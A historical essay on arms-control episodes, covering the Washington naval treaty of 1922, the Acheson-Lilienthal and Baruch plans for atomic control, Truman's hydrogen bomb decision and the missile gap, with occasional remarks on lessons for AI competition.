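Historians generally attribute the decisions for war to a crisis in the Balkans and the rivalry of the continental armies, not to the naval race. Bönker, in 1914-1918-online, argues that the race contributed indirectly. It spread distrust and made it harder for either public to see shared interests. Germany's defeat in the race added to its leaders' fear that their country was slipping as a world power, a fear he considers a necessary condition for the risks they took in July 1914. In Britain, the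 memory of the naval challenge influenced the decision to fight when Germany invaded Belgium and France. Historians disagree about how much even this indirect influence mattered. Specialists on German policy still stress how serious the challenge was, while many historians of the Royal Navy now think that Britain planned its fleet to defend a worldwide empire and that Germany was only one of its concerns.

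## The Washington naval treaty, 1921 to 1936

Within a few years of the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), as Britain and Germany had before the war. This time the competitors agreed to stop. In February 1922, they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that halted nearly all capital ship construction for ten years. Its limits lasted until the end of 1936.

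### Three building programmes

In 1916 Congress approved the largest naval expansion in American history, including ten battleships and six battle cruisers. By November 1921 the United States had finished one of the sixteen and spent more than $330 million on the rest, according to the speech and proposal in Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). Japan's "eight-eight" plan called for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old (Costlow, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, 2022), which would have meant replacing about two ships every year. Britain had completed the huge battle cruiser *Hood* and was spending money on four more of that type.

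All three governments had trouble paying for their navies. Military spending took nearly half of Japan's budget during a postwar recession. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, had designed the eight-eight plan, yet he told a parliamentary subcommittee in February 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States (quoted by Sadao Asada in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, 1994). Four years of war had weakened Britain, which also faced labour unrest at home and revolts in its empire.

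The United States could afford the ships most easily, but many in Congress did not want to buy them. Senator William Borah tried to cut the money for battleships and introduced a resolution directing the president to call an arms conference. President Warren Harding resisted until public support for disarmament grew too strong. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, he then planned to negotiate patiently and tell the other powers "it's a race" if they refused.

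### Hughes's offer

Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap. He had kept the plan secret until then. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) adds that he consulted American naval officers without letting them take control.

Hughes argued that governments could not regulate a building competition, because each programme led to another, and so they had to end it at once. The table shows the tonnage his proposal would have removed.

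| | Ships under construction or planned | Older ships | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 15 ships, 618,000 tons | 15 ships, 227,740 tons | 845,740 |
| **Britain** | 4 ships, 172,000 tons | 19 ships, 411,375 tons | 583,375 |
| **Japan** | 7 ships, 289,100 tons | 10 ships, 159,828 tons | 448,928 |

Japan would also have given up eight ships for which it had not yet gathered material. Britain had already scrapped some of the older ships on its list.

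The United States offered to destroy new ships with a greater total tonnage than the 500,650-ton fleet it proposed to keep. This was a more costly signal than Churchill's offer of a naval holiday before the war, but the United States would scrap nothing unless the others did, and it would remain well ahead of Japan.

The final treaty changed the list a little because Japan wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, its newest battleship. To preserve the balance, the United States finished two battleships already under construction and Britain built two new ones, and each scrapped older ships in return.

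### The terms

The treaty limited total capital-ship tonnage after replacement to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. It also capped each capital ship at 35,000 tons and its guns at 16 inches (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). Apart from a few listed exceptions, no signatory could begin building a new capital ship until November 1931.

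Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 per cent of American strength, and American planners insisted on 60. Both navies thought the difference might decide a war. Japanese officers concluded from American war plans obtained by Tokyo that the US Navy needed at least one and a half times Japan's strength to cross the Pacific and win. The American advantage would be 1.43 to 1 if Japan had 70 per cent, slightly below that threshold, and 1.67 to 1 if Japan had 60 per cent, which was above it. Any ratio that made one side feel safe therefore alarmed the other, as the security dilemma predicts.

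Kato Tomosaburo accepted 60 per cent in exchange for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands on the American side, Hong Kong on the British side, and Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island groups on the Japanese side. It exempted Hawaii, and Singapore lay outside its boundary. An American fleet sailing toward Japan, or a Japanese fleet heading east, would now arrive with no well-equipped base nearby. In Jervis's terms, the ban moved the offence-defence balance toward defence, so each side could tolerate a ratio that would otherwise have been dangerous.

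### What made agreement possible

Capital ships were easy to count because they took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval attachés and journalists could watch, so a country that broke the building holiday would have given its rivals time to respond. The treaty set up no inspectorate, but it required governments to tell each other the dimensions of each new ship and the date its construction began, and to remove guns, ammunition and other essential equipment from scrapped ships within six months. Tonnage was harder to check, because outsiders could count hulls but not weigh them. Japan and Italy later built cruisers well over their permitted size. Hughes didn't propose limits on naval aircraft, because countries could easily convert commercial aircraft to naval use.

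American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's cables to its delegation. Kato said publicly in November that Japan ought to have slightly more than 60 per cent. In a U.S. Department of State telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes told his ambassador in Tokyo to press the Japanese government not to insist on this. The decoded cables confirmed press reports about what Japan would accept, so Hughes could hold firm with little risk of losing the treaty. But Kato had decided when he heard Hughes's speech that Japan would have to agree, so the codebreaking probably helped Hughes get the ratio he wanted more than it helped him get a treaty.

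The powers also dealt with some of the disputes behind the shipbuilding. Britain and Japan replaced their alliance, which Americans distrusted, with a four-power pact, and nine countries signed a treaty on China. The political scientist Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), distinguishes arms control that is part of a political settlement from arms control that only sets technical limits. Washington belongs to the first kind. The later naval conferences dealt mostly with ratios, tonnage and guns, while the political settlement in East Asia broke down.

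### Why Japan and the United States agreed

Structure explains most of Japan's decision. The encyclopaedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* puts Japan at 55 per cent of American capital-ship strength and 18 per cent of American economic output at the start of the talks. Japan's relative naval strength would probably have fallen in an unlimited race. The treaty guaranteed Japan 60 per cent and scrapped a large American programme. On these figures, Japan preferred mutual restraint to a race, and it had little to gain by cheating because the United States would notice and could build faster. Japan therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, provided its leaders saw the situation this way.

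Japan's naval leaders disagreed about how to respond to America's industrial advantage. Kato Tomosaburo concluded from the First World War that military power rested on industry and trade. Since Japan could not match America in either, he wanted to avoid a war and the naval race that might lead to one. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation, thought the same industrial gap meant that Japan needed a larger fleet in peacetime and a quick, decisive battle if war came. He argued that America could turn its factories to building warships once a war began, while Japan would have to fight with what it already had.

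Kato Kanji's view was close to the navy's official position. In July 1921 its committee on arms limitation had called 70 per cent an absolute requirement. Kato Tomosaburo ignored the committee. When Kato Kanji sent objections to Tokyo without his chief's knowledge, he found that Kato Tomosaburo had already secured the support of the government and of Admiral Togo, the navy's greatest hero. Prime Minister Hara Kei had chosen Kato Tomosaburo to lead the delegation because he thought nobody else could restrain the navy. With a weaker navy minister, Japan might well have held out for 70 per cent. The United States might then have outbuilt Japan, but this is less certain than the structural account assumes.

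That uncertainty also affects how much Hughes gave up. Harding wanted a proposal drastic enough to guarantee congressional support for shipbuilding if other countries rejected it, which suggests that he doubted Congress would pay otherwise. Part of the American lead depended on ships that had not been completed. Hughes still chose how to use that lead. He could have offered to slow construction or bargained privately, ship by ship, and many American admirals thought he gave away too much. His large public offer made it hard for any of the three governments, including his own, to resume building.

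### Competition moves to cruisers

Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France refused to accept a low limit on submarines, so Britain would not limit the ships it needed to hunt them. For these types, the treaty restricted only the size of individual cruisers, to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. All the major navies began building cruisers up to that limit, and Japanese officers came to regard them as "semi-capital ships".

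The navies also looked for other ways to do the work they had planned for battleships. Japanese planners wanted large, fast submarines to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. American planners, who could no longer expect forward bases, asked for longer-range submarines and more aircraft carriers. The treaty limited total carrier tonnage but allowed each country to convert two capital ships it was due to scrap into carriers. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both on Hughes's list for scrapping, and used them in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

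This competition was smaller than the one it replaced. Naval budgets fell in the 1920s, and President Calvin Coolidge let Congress authorise eight large cruisers but fund only two. Historians generally agree that the treaties reduced military spending, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The treaties did not stop the navies from planning to fight each other.

At Geneva in 1927 the three governments tried to extend the limits to smaller warships. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers to protect its sea routes and to limit the size of cruisers, but the Americans would not agree. The Japanese delegates worked out a compromise with the British at 65 per cent for cruisers and destroyers, but Osumi Mineo, the vice-minister in Tokyo and an ally of Kato Kanji, rejected it. The conference failed over the Anglo-American quarrel before the dispute among the Japanese could reach a crisis.

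### London, 1930

The Depression made spending cuts urgent, and the three governments met again in London in January 1930. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* records that Japan's cabinet had resolved to demand 70 per cent of American strength both in large cruisers and in auxiliary warships overall (cruisers, destroyers and submarines). The cabinet also wanted to keep Japan's 78,000 tons of submarines.

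| | Japan's demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **All auxiliary warships** | 70 per cent | 69.75 per cent |
| **Large cruisers** | 70 per cent | about 60 per cent, though slow American building would leave Japan above 70 per cent until about 1936 |
| **Submarines** | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, equal to the United States |

The delegations also extended the battleship holiday to 1936. The civilians leading Japan's delegation thought the treaty came close to everything Japan had asked for. Kato Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, called the American terms "only the crust of a pie without filling". His complaint had some basis. Japan already had 74 per cent of American auxiliary strength and more than 80 per cent in large cruisers, because the United States had built so few of these ships. Under the treaty, Japan had to let the Americans catch up. It also had to give up many of the submarines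 on which its war plan relied.

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms after Emperor Hirohito told him to conclude a treaty quickly in the interest of peace. He got it ratified, but a gunman shot him in November 1930 and he died the following year. Kato Tomosaburo, who had overruled the staff almost alone in 1921, had died in 1923, and no later navy minister had his authority. To get a similar result in 1930, Hamaguchi needed the support of the emperor, a respected retired statesman and the navy's moderate leaders, who lost most of their influence in the effort.

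### Japan's withdrawal

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. At a second London conference it demanded equal limits for all three navies, and when Britain and the United States refused, its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The treaty expired at the end of that year.

Several outside pressures had changed by the mid-1930s. Ships and aircraft had longer ranges, so the Pacific gave Japan less protection. In a 1929 study, Japanese staff complained that large cruisers had "seemingly reduced" the Pacific to an American lake. In the 1920s governments had cut warships to restore prosperity, but by the mid-1930s shipbuilding seemed a good way to create jobs. After 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt began building the US fleet up to its treaty limits, which threatened the favourable position that American neglect had given Japan.

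These pressures help explain why leaving became more attractive, but the Japanese navy had turned against the treaties earlier. In its 1923 defence policy, which Kato Kanji strongly influenced, the navy called a clash with the United States inevitable. In July 1930, before Japan's army seized Manchuria and before Roosevelt took office, the navy's senior officers formally told the emperor that they opposed keeping the London limits beyond 1936. The United States could still outbuild Japan by a wide margin, so the main structural reason for accepting limits remained.

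Officers senior enough to argue their case had also recommended a workable alternative to withdrawal. In 1928 a naval committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo judged the Washington treaty advantageous on the whole, because it held two much richer countries to a fixed ratio. The committee saw no dispute with the United States serious enough to cause a war. It still wanted 70 per cent in smaller warships, so even the treaty's supporters were not ready to accept whatever the Americans offered.

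The treaty had helped its opponents in the Japanese navy. Personnel cuts angered the navy more than the loss of ships did, and the naval academy admitted less than a fifth as many cadets in 1922 as in the year before. Three of the young officers involved in the political assassination of 15 May 1932 came from classes that these cuts had hit hard. Osumi, navy minister from 1933, forced out many of the senior officers who supported limits. By the time the cabinet had to decide whether to withdraw from the treaty, few people who could have led the navy in another direction were still in office.

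American and British leaders made little effort to save the system. Roosevelt sent the navy's top admiral and a senior diplomat to London instead of his cabinet secretaries, and Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin stayed out of the talks. Both governments expected to win a naval race against Japan. Kato Tomosaburo had expected the same outcome when he accepted the ratio.

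## International control of the atom and the hydrogen bomb decision, 1945 to 1952

The Washington treaty needed no inspectors because foreign attachés could watch a battleship being built. Nobody could keep track of atomic bombs that way, and the first attempts to limit them failed. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its nuclear plants, and eventually its bombs, to an international authority, but on terms the Soviet Union would not accept. In 1949 the American government's scientific advisers urged it not to rush into building a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, but President Harry Truman went ahead.

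Fear of a rival led the United States to build the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely the work of the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, to build a bomb before Germany did. But the German programme did not progress far, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of this period for its lessons about AI. German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In late 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little Germany had done. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed.

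### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Three others were business executives, and the fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their findings and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

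The consultants first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, but rejected it. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve the same steps until late in the process, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with its material. A single plant for separating the explosive form of uranium would need about 300 inspectors to question people of every rank and track where scientists worked. Inspectors could not look for a factory that used a process they had never heard of. Good scientists would not want to do dreary police work. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

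They proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make bomb material. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies would keep the safer activities, such as small research reactors, medical isotopes and, in time, power stations running on fuel leased from the Authority.

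This would have made inspection much simpler. Any uranium mine or separation plant outside the Authority would have been illegal whatever its owner's intentions, and Barnard and colleagues expected inspectors to spot a forbidden plant much more easily than the misuse of a lawful one.

The consultants also planned for failure. The Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it, so it would spread plants and stockpiles among countries in what the consultants called a strategic balance. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and could take over those on their own soil. This would limit the harm from being cheated, as Jervis later recommended.

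When the consultants left power stations in national hands, they relied on their belief that the Authority could "denature" fuel so that nobody could readily use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this isn't technically possible. The consultants also wrongly thought that fusing light nuclei, the reaction that powers the sun and the hydrogen bomb, was out of reach for the foreseeable future. That mistake mattered less to the plan, since a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to ignite it, and therefore needs uranium or plutonium.

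### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American plan to the twelve-country UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but reduced what it would own. In Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, his version let private companies go on mining and refining uranium under supervision.

Baruch's larger change was to demand, in his speech of 14 June 1946, "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could use its Security Council veto to escape (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for a long debate.

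Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause probably added little to anyone's security, because the only real sanction against a great power was war, and a Soviet veto could not have stopped the United States from fighting one. But the Soviet government saw the veto as its protection in an organisation where it expected to lose most votes.

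Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft convention. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of scientific information and the observance of the ban, and the veto would remain. In late July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

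The Soviet position on inspection softened that autumn. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, uses Stalin's cables to trace the change in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020). In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his side appeared to oppose all verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, though the Soviet Union still wanted the ban on atomic weapons to come first.

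The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that the delegates drafting the Commission's final report could not agree on a passage under which no violator could escape punishment "by veto or otherwise". The Soviet delegate took no part in the drafting. On 30 December ten countries voted for the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention effectively ended the plan, since the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

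### Who gives up what first

Both governments said they wanted a world without national atomic weapons. They disagreed about the order of the steps.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | Countries ratify a treaty, and the Authority surveys uranium and thorium everywhere. | Countries ratify a ban, and the United States destroys its bombs within three months. |
| **Later** | The Authority takes over dangerous plants in stages, while the United States releases technical information. | Committees under the Security Council watch over the ban. |
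| **Last** | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock. | Countries negotiate further controls. |
| **If the process breaks down halfway** | The United States still has its bombs, and the Soviet Union has disclosed its resources. | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union may have a secret programme. |

The consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". That advantage gave Moscow a good reason to refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its territory in return for a promise that some later American government would disarm. The surveyors' maps of Soviet mines and plants could also have helped American bombers find targets. The United States could have stopped early after giving up little, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden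 U.S. veto".

The Soviet Union would not even have controlled when the process moved from one stage to the next. Baruch's December draft, which Gromyko (1946) sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, let the Commission decide when each stage was complete. The Commission decided by majority, and the final vote showed how little support the Soviet Union had there.

The Soviet sequence put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed the world's only atomic bombs before anyone had checked whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American leaders were also bringing their army home from Europe while large Soviet forces stayed, and they saw the bomb as the counterweight to those forces, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history.

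Jervis's advice to split a large bargain into small steps helps less when the two sides are trading such different things. A country can rebuild a bomb it has given up, but it cannot take back information it has disclosed. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts the United States would have to disclose just to explain its plan might save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year effort. The Soviet Union would find it just as hard to make the location of a plant secret again.

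Baruch made the American offer harder to accept, but a more tactful envoy would probably have failed too. The Acheson-Lilienthal version also let the United States keep its bombs during the transition, and Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the country to stop making them at the outset. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is a loyal diplomat's recollection. The cables are consistent with it, though they contain no such statement by Stalin.

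British policy also supports the structural explanation. Britain had an elected government and no reason to fear an American attack, yet it restarted its own bomb project after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in October 1952. A country evidently did not need a dictator like Stalin to want its own bomb.

### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American intelligence officers had expected. American officials began looking for a response, and some scientists proposed the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super.

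An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb uses the energy of an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei of hydrogen. Designers can keep adding fusion fuel, so the bomb's power has no obvious limit except the weight an aircraft can carry. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had worked on the idea since 1942, but in 1949 nobody had a design that would work.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's atomic bombs, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against it. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he disliked the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

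The committee gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But it thought such a large bomb would mainly be useful for destroying cities, and that American atomic bombs could already inflict terrible damage in reply to any attack. The committee was not arguing for disarmament, since it also recommended making more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

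Building the Super would have taken reactor time away from making those bombs. The designs of 1949 needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. A neutron in a reactor can make one atom of tritium or one atom of plutonium, and the plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much. Making a kilogram of tritium therefore meant forgoing roughly 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about a dozen bombs like the one used on Nagasaki.

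Members differed on how far to go in renouncing the weapon. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote in an annex that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever build it. They hoped that American restraint would set an example. They argued that if the Russians built one anyway, American atomic bombs would be an adequate reply.

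Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, wrote a separate annex. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", stronger language than the majority's. They also proposed that the president declare it wrong to start such a programme and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States would very probably detect another country's test even without inspectors, and that American atomic bombs would protect it if a country broke the pledge.

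The Fermi-Rabi proposal avoided much of the trouble of 1946. Nobody had a hydrogen bomb, so nobody would have to surrender one first. Foreigners would not have to enter Soviet territory either, because a large explosion spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far outside the country, as American aircraft had just done. The pledge could not have stopped calculations or laboratory work, but a government could hardly rely on such a complicated weapon without testing it.

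### Strauss, Teller and Truman's decision

Three of the agency's five commissioners, including Lilienthal, by then its chairman, opposed going ahead. Lewis Strauss was the more determined of the other two. He wrote to Truman on 25 November 1949 that the United States had to be "as completely armed as any possible enemy" and should not unilaterally renounce a weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to get. That argument would apply to any rival. He also argued that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the bomb on moral grounds, a claim that depended on who governed in Moscow.

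Teller thought the United States would be in a hopeless position if the Soviet Union demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first. In a March 1950 article, he wrote that scientists' job was to find out how to make the weapon and explain its effects, and that the American people should decide whether to build or use it. But Teller had lobbied hard for the bomb, along with the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez.

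The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, called renunciation "foolhardy altruism". Acheson, now Secretary of State, listened to Oppenheimer's case but did not see how the United States could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. This was a fair objection to the majority annex, but a much weaker one to Fermi and Rabi's suggestion of asking for a pledge and watching for tests.

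On 31 January 1950 Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, brought Truman their recommendation to proceed with the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal had signed it but began to explain his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman announced the decision the same day. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to passing secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, Truman approved preparations for production.

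Truman told his staff a few days after the meeting that there had really been no decision to make. The pressure on him was heavy. The Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, the communists had just won the civil war in China, and a senator had revealed the secret debate on television. Another president would probably have found it hard to renounce the weapon outright. But eight of the government's best-qualified advisers and most of its atomic energy commissioners disagreed with him, so he did have an alternative. He could also have approved research while sounding out Moscow about a test ban, but none of the three men who came to see him offered that option.

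### The tests

Truman's order did not produce a working design. Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original scheme would probably fail. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate stage of fusion fuel. Oppenheimer and several other opponents of the crash programme dropped their technical objections once they saw the new scheme.

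The table gives yields in kilotons and megatons, equivalent to thousands and millions of tons of TNT.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **First atomic bomb** | 16 July 1945, about 21 kilotons | 29 August 1949, about 22 kilotons |
| **First large test involving fusion** | 9 May 1951, 225 kilotons | 12 August 1953, 400 kilotons |
| **First two-stage hydrogen device** | 1 November 1952, 10.4 megatons | 22 November 1955, 1.6 megatons |

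The American test of 1952 and the Soviet test of 1953 are not directly comparable. The American device, called Mike, weighed more than 70 tonnes and needed a refrigeration plant to keep its fuel liquid, so it was no use as a weapon. An aircraft could carry the Soviet bomb, which led some people to conclude that Moscow had pulled ahead. But that bomb had a single-stage design, got most of its energy from fission and could not have reached the yields of a two-stage design like Mike's.

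### Could the United States have waited?

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs and later became a dissident, thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and his circle already understood what the weapon could do, and that they would have kept developing it whether they took an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness.

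Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) supports him on the main point. Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb was under way before Truman's decision. Soviet physicists had written a first report on fusion explosives by the end of 1945. A group that included Sakharov began work in Moscow in 1948, and by the end of that year it had the basic idea for the bomb tested in 1953. Holloway found no Soviet debate like the American one, because the people involved saw the hydrogen bomb as the natural next step after the atomic bomb.

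In *The Advisors* (1976), Herbert York asked whether it would have mattered if the United States had waited while the Soviet Union went ahead with the hydrogen bomb. York was arguing against his own earlier work, since he had been the first director of Livermore, the laboratory the government set up in 1952 largely to speed up hydrogen bomb development. He considered an unfavourable case in which the Soviet programme kept to its real dates and the United States began a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. The United States had taken 33 months to get from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At the same speed, a programme begun in August 1953 would have tested a two-stage device in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union.

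York thought the United States could safely have accepted such a delay. In November 1952 it tested a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb, more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953. It also had roughly ten times as many atomic bombs as the Soviet Union, and Soviet factories could not have changed that in six months. He also thought the Soviet programme might well have gone more slowly without an American one to keep up with.

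Sakharov could be right that Stalin would not have reciprocated American restraint, and York could still be right that the United States could have held back safely. York's claim depends more on hindsight than Sakharov's. He knew when the Soviet tests took place, while Truman's advisers had just seen the Soviet Union produce an atomic bomb sooner than expected, and they soon learned that Fuchs had known about the early work on the Super. Still, the General Advisory Committee had argued, without knowing the Soviet test dates, that a large stock of atomic bombs would deter an attack.

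In *Danger and Survival* (1988), McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued that the United States should have explored an agreement to ban hydrogen bomb tests before either side had conducted one. He thought both governments had missed this option between a crash programme and unilateral restraint. The Fermi-Rabi annex came close to this idea, but nobody developed it into a proposal for Truman, and no American official raised it with Moscow.

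The idea came up again in 1952, when Bundy was secretary to a State Department panel on disarmament. Its members included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war. The panel advised postponing the Mike test, which was due a few days before the presidential election. It wanted to leave the decision to the next president and keep open the chance of an agreement not to test. Senior officials rejected the advice in October, and the test took place on schedule.

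The United States would have lost little by proposing a test ban. Its laboratories could have continued their design work during the talks, and it could have tested if the Soviet Union refused or broke the agreement. Stalin might well have refused, since a ban would have left the United States far ahead in atomic bombs just as his scientists were preparing a weapon of their own. The two governments would also have had to agree on which tests the ban covered, because atomic bombs can contain a little fusion fuel and the largest were as powerful as the first Soviet fusion bomb.

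Bush told a government hearing in 1954 that it had been a grave error to hold the test without first seeking such an agreement. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test, but nobody debating the test date in the autumn of 1952 could have counted on that.

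## The missile gap and the treaty limiting missile defence, 1957 to 1972

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States in about half an hour. Two months later the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and called this expected shortfall the missile gap. The gap never appeared, but the United States built a large missile force, and the Soviet Union later built a larger one. In 1972 the two governments agreed to have almost no defences against each other's missiles.

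### Forecasts and photographs

American intelligence officers knew little about what Soviet leaders intended, so they began by estimating what Soviet factories could make. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who claimed to have invented the phrase "missile gap", recalled their reasoning in a comment printed with Albert Wohlstetter's *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974). They estimated that Soviet factories could produce about 150 ICBMs by 1961. American nuclear forces presented only about 50 targets, and the United States had no system to warn of a missile attack, so a surprise attack might destroy nearly all of those forces.

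U-2 spy planes found no sign of a large Soviet deployment, but they had photographed only part of the country. By 1960 the agencies disagreed widely, as the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show. The dispute ended only after satellites, which first flew successfully in August 1960, began photographing the areas the U-2 had missed. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

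| Soviet ICBM launchers | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| **Air Force forecast, 1960** | 200 | 700 |
| **CIA forecast, 1960** | 150 | 400 |
| **Army and Navy forecast, 1960** | 50 | 200 |
| **Joint estimate, September 1961** | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| **Air Force dissent, September 1961** | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Later evidence** | 4, plus pads at the test range | about 100 |

The analysts also concluded that the force was so small because Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, the Soviets had built 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe.

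### Who gained from the error

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles, and the mistake made his threats over Berlin more credible. He lost this advantage in October 1961, when an American official announced that the United States was well ahead. Many historians think this was one reason he sent shorter-range missiles, of which he had plenty, to Cuba in 1962.

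John F. Kennedy won votes in 1960 by warning of the missile gap. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, made the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, told WGBH in *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that Air Force officers had misread thin evidence without meaning to mislead anyone. An organisation can benefit from a mistake it sincerely believes, so the fact that someone gains from a claimed gap doesn't show that the claim is false. The same applies to present claims about China and AI.

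McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. The timing of the orders casts doubt on this. In March 1961 Kennedy raised the planned number of submarines carrying Polaris missiles from 19 to 29 and doubled the capacity to build Minuteman, the new American ICBM. The programme kept growing after the satellite evidence arrived that September. McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) put the American force at 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 41 submarines with 656 missiles. Eisenhower had ordered fewer missiles when forecasts of the Soviet missile force were much higher.

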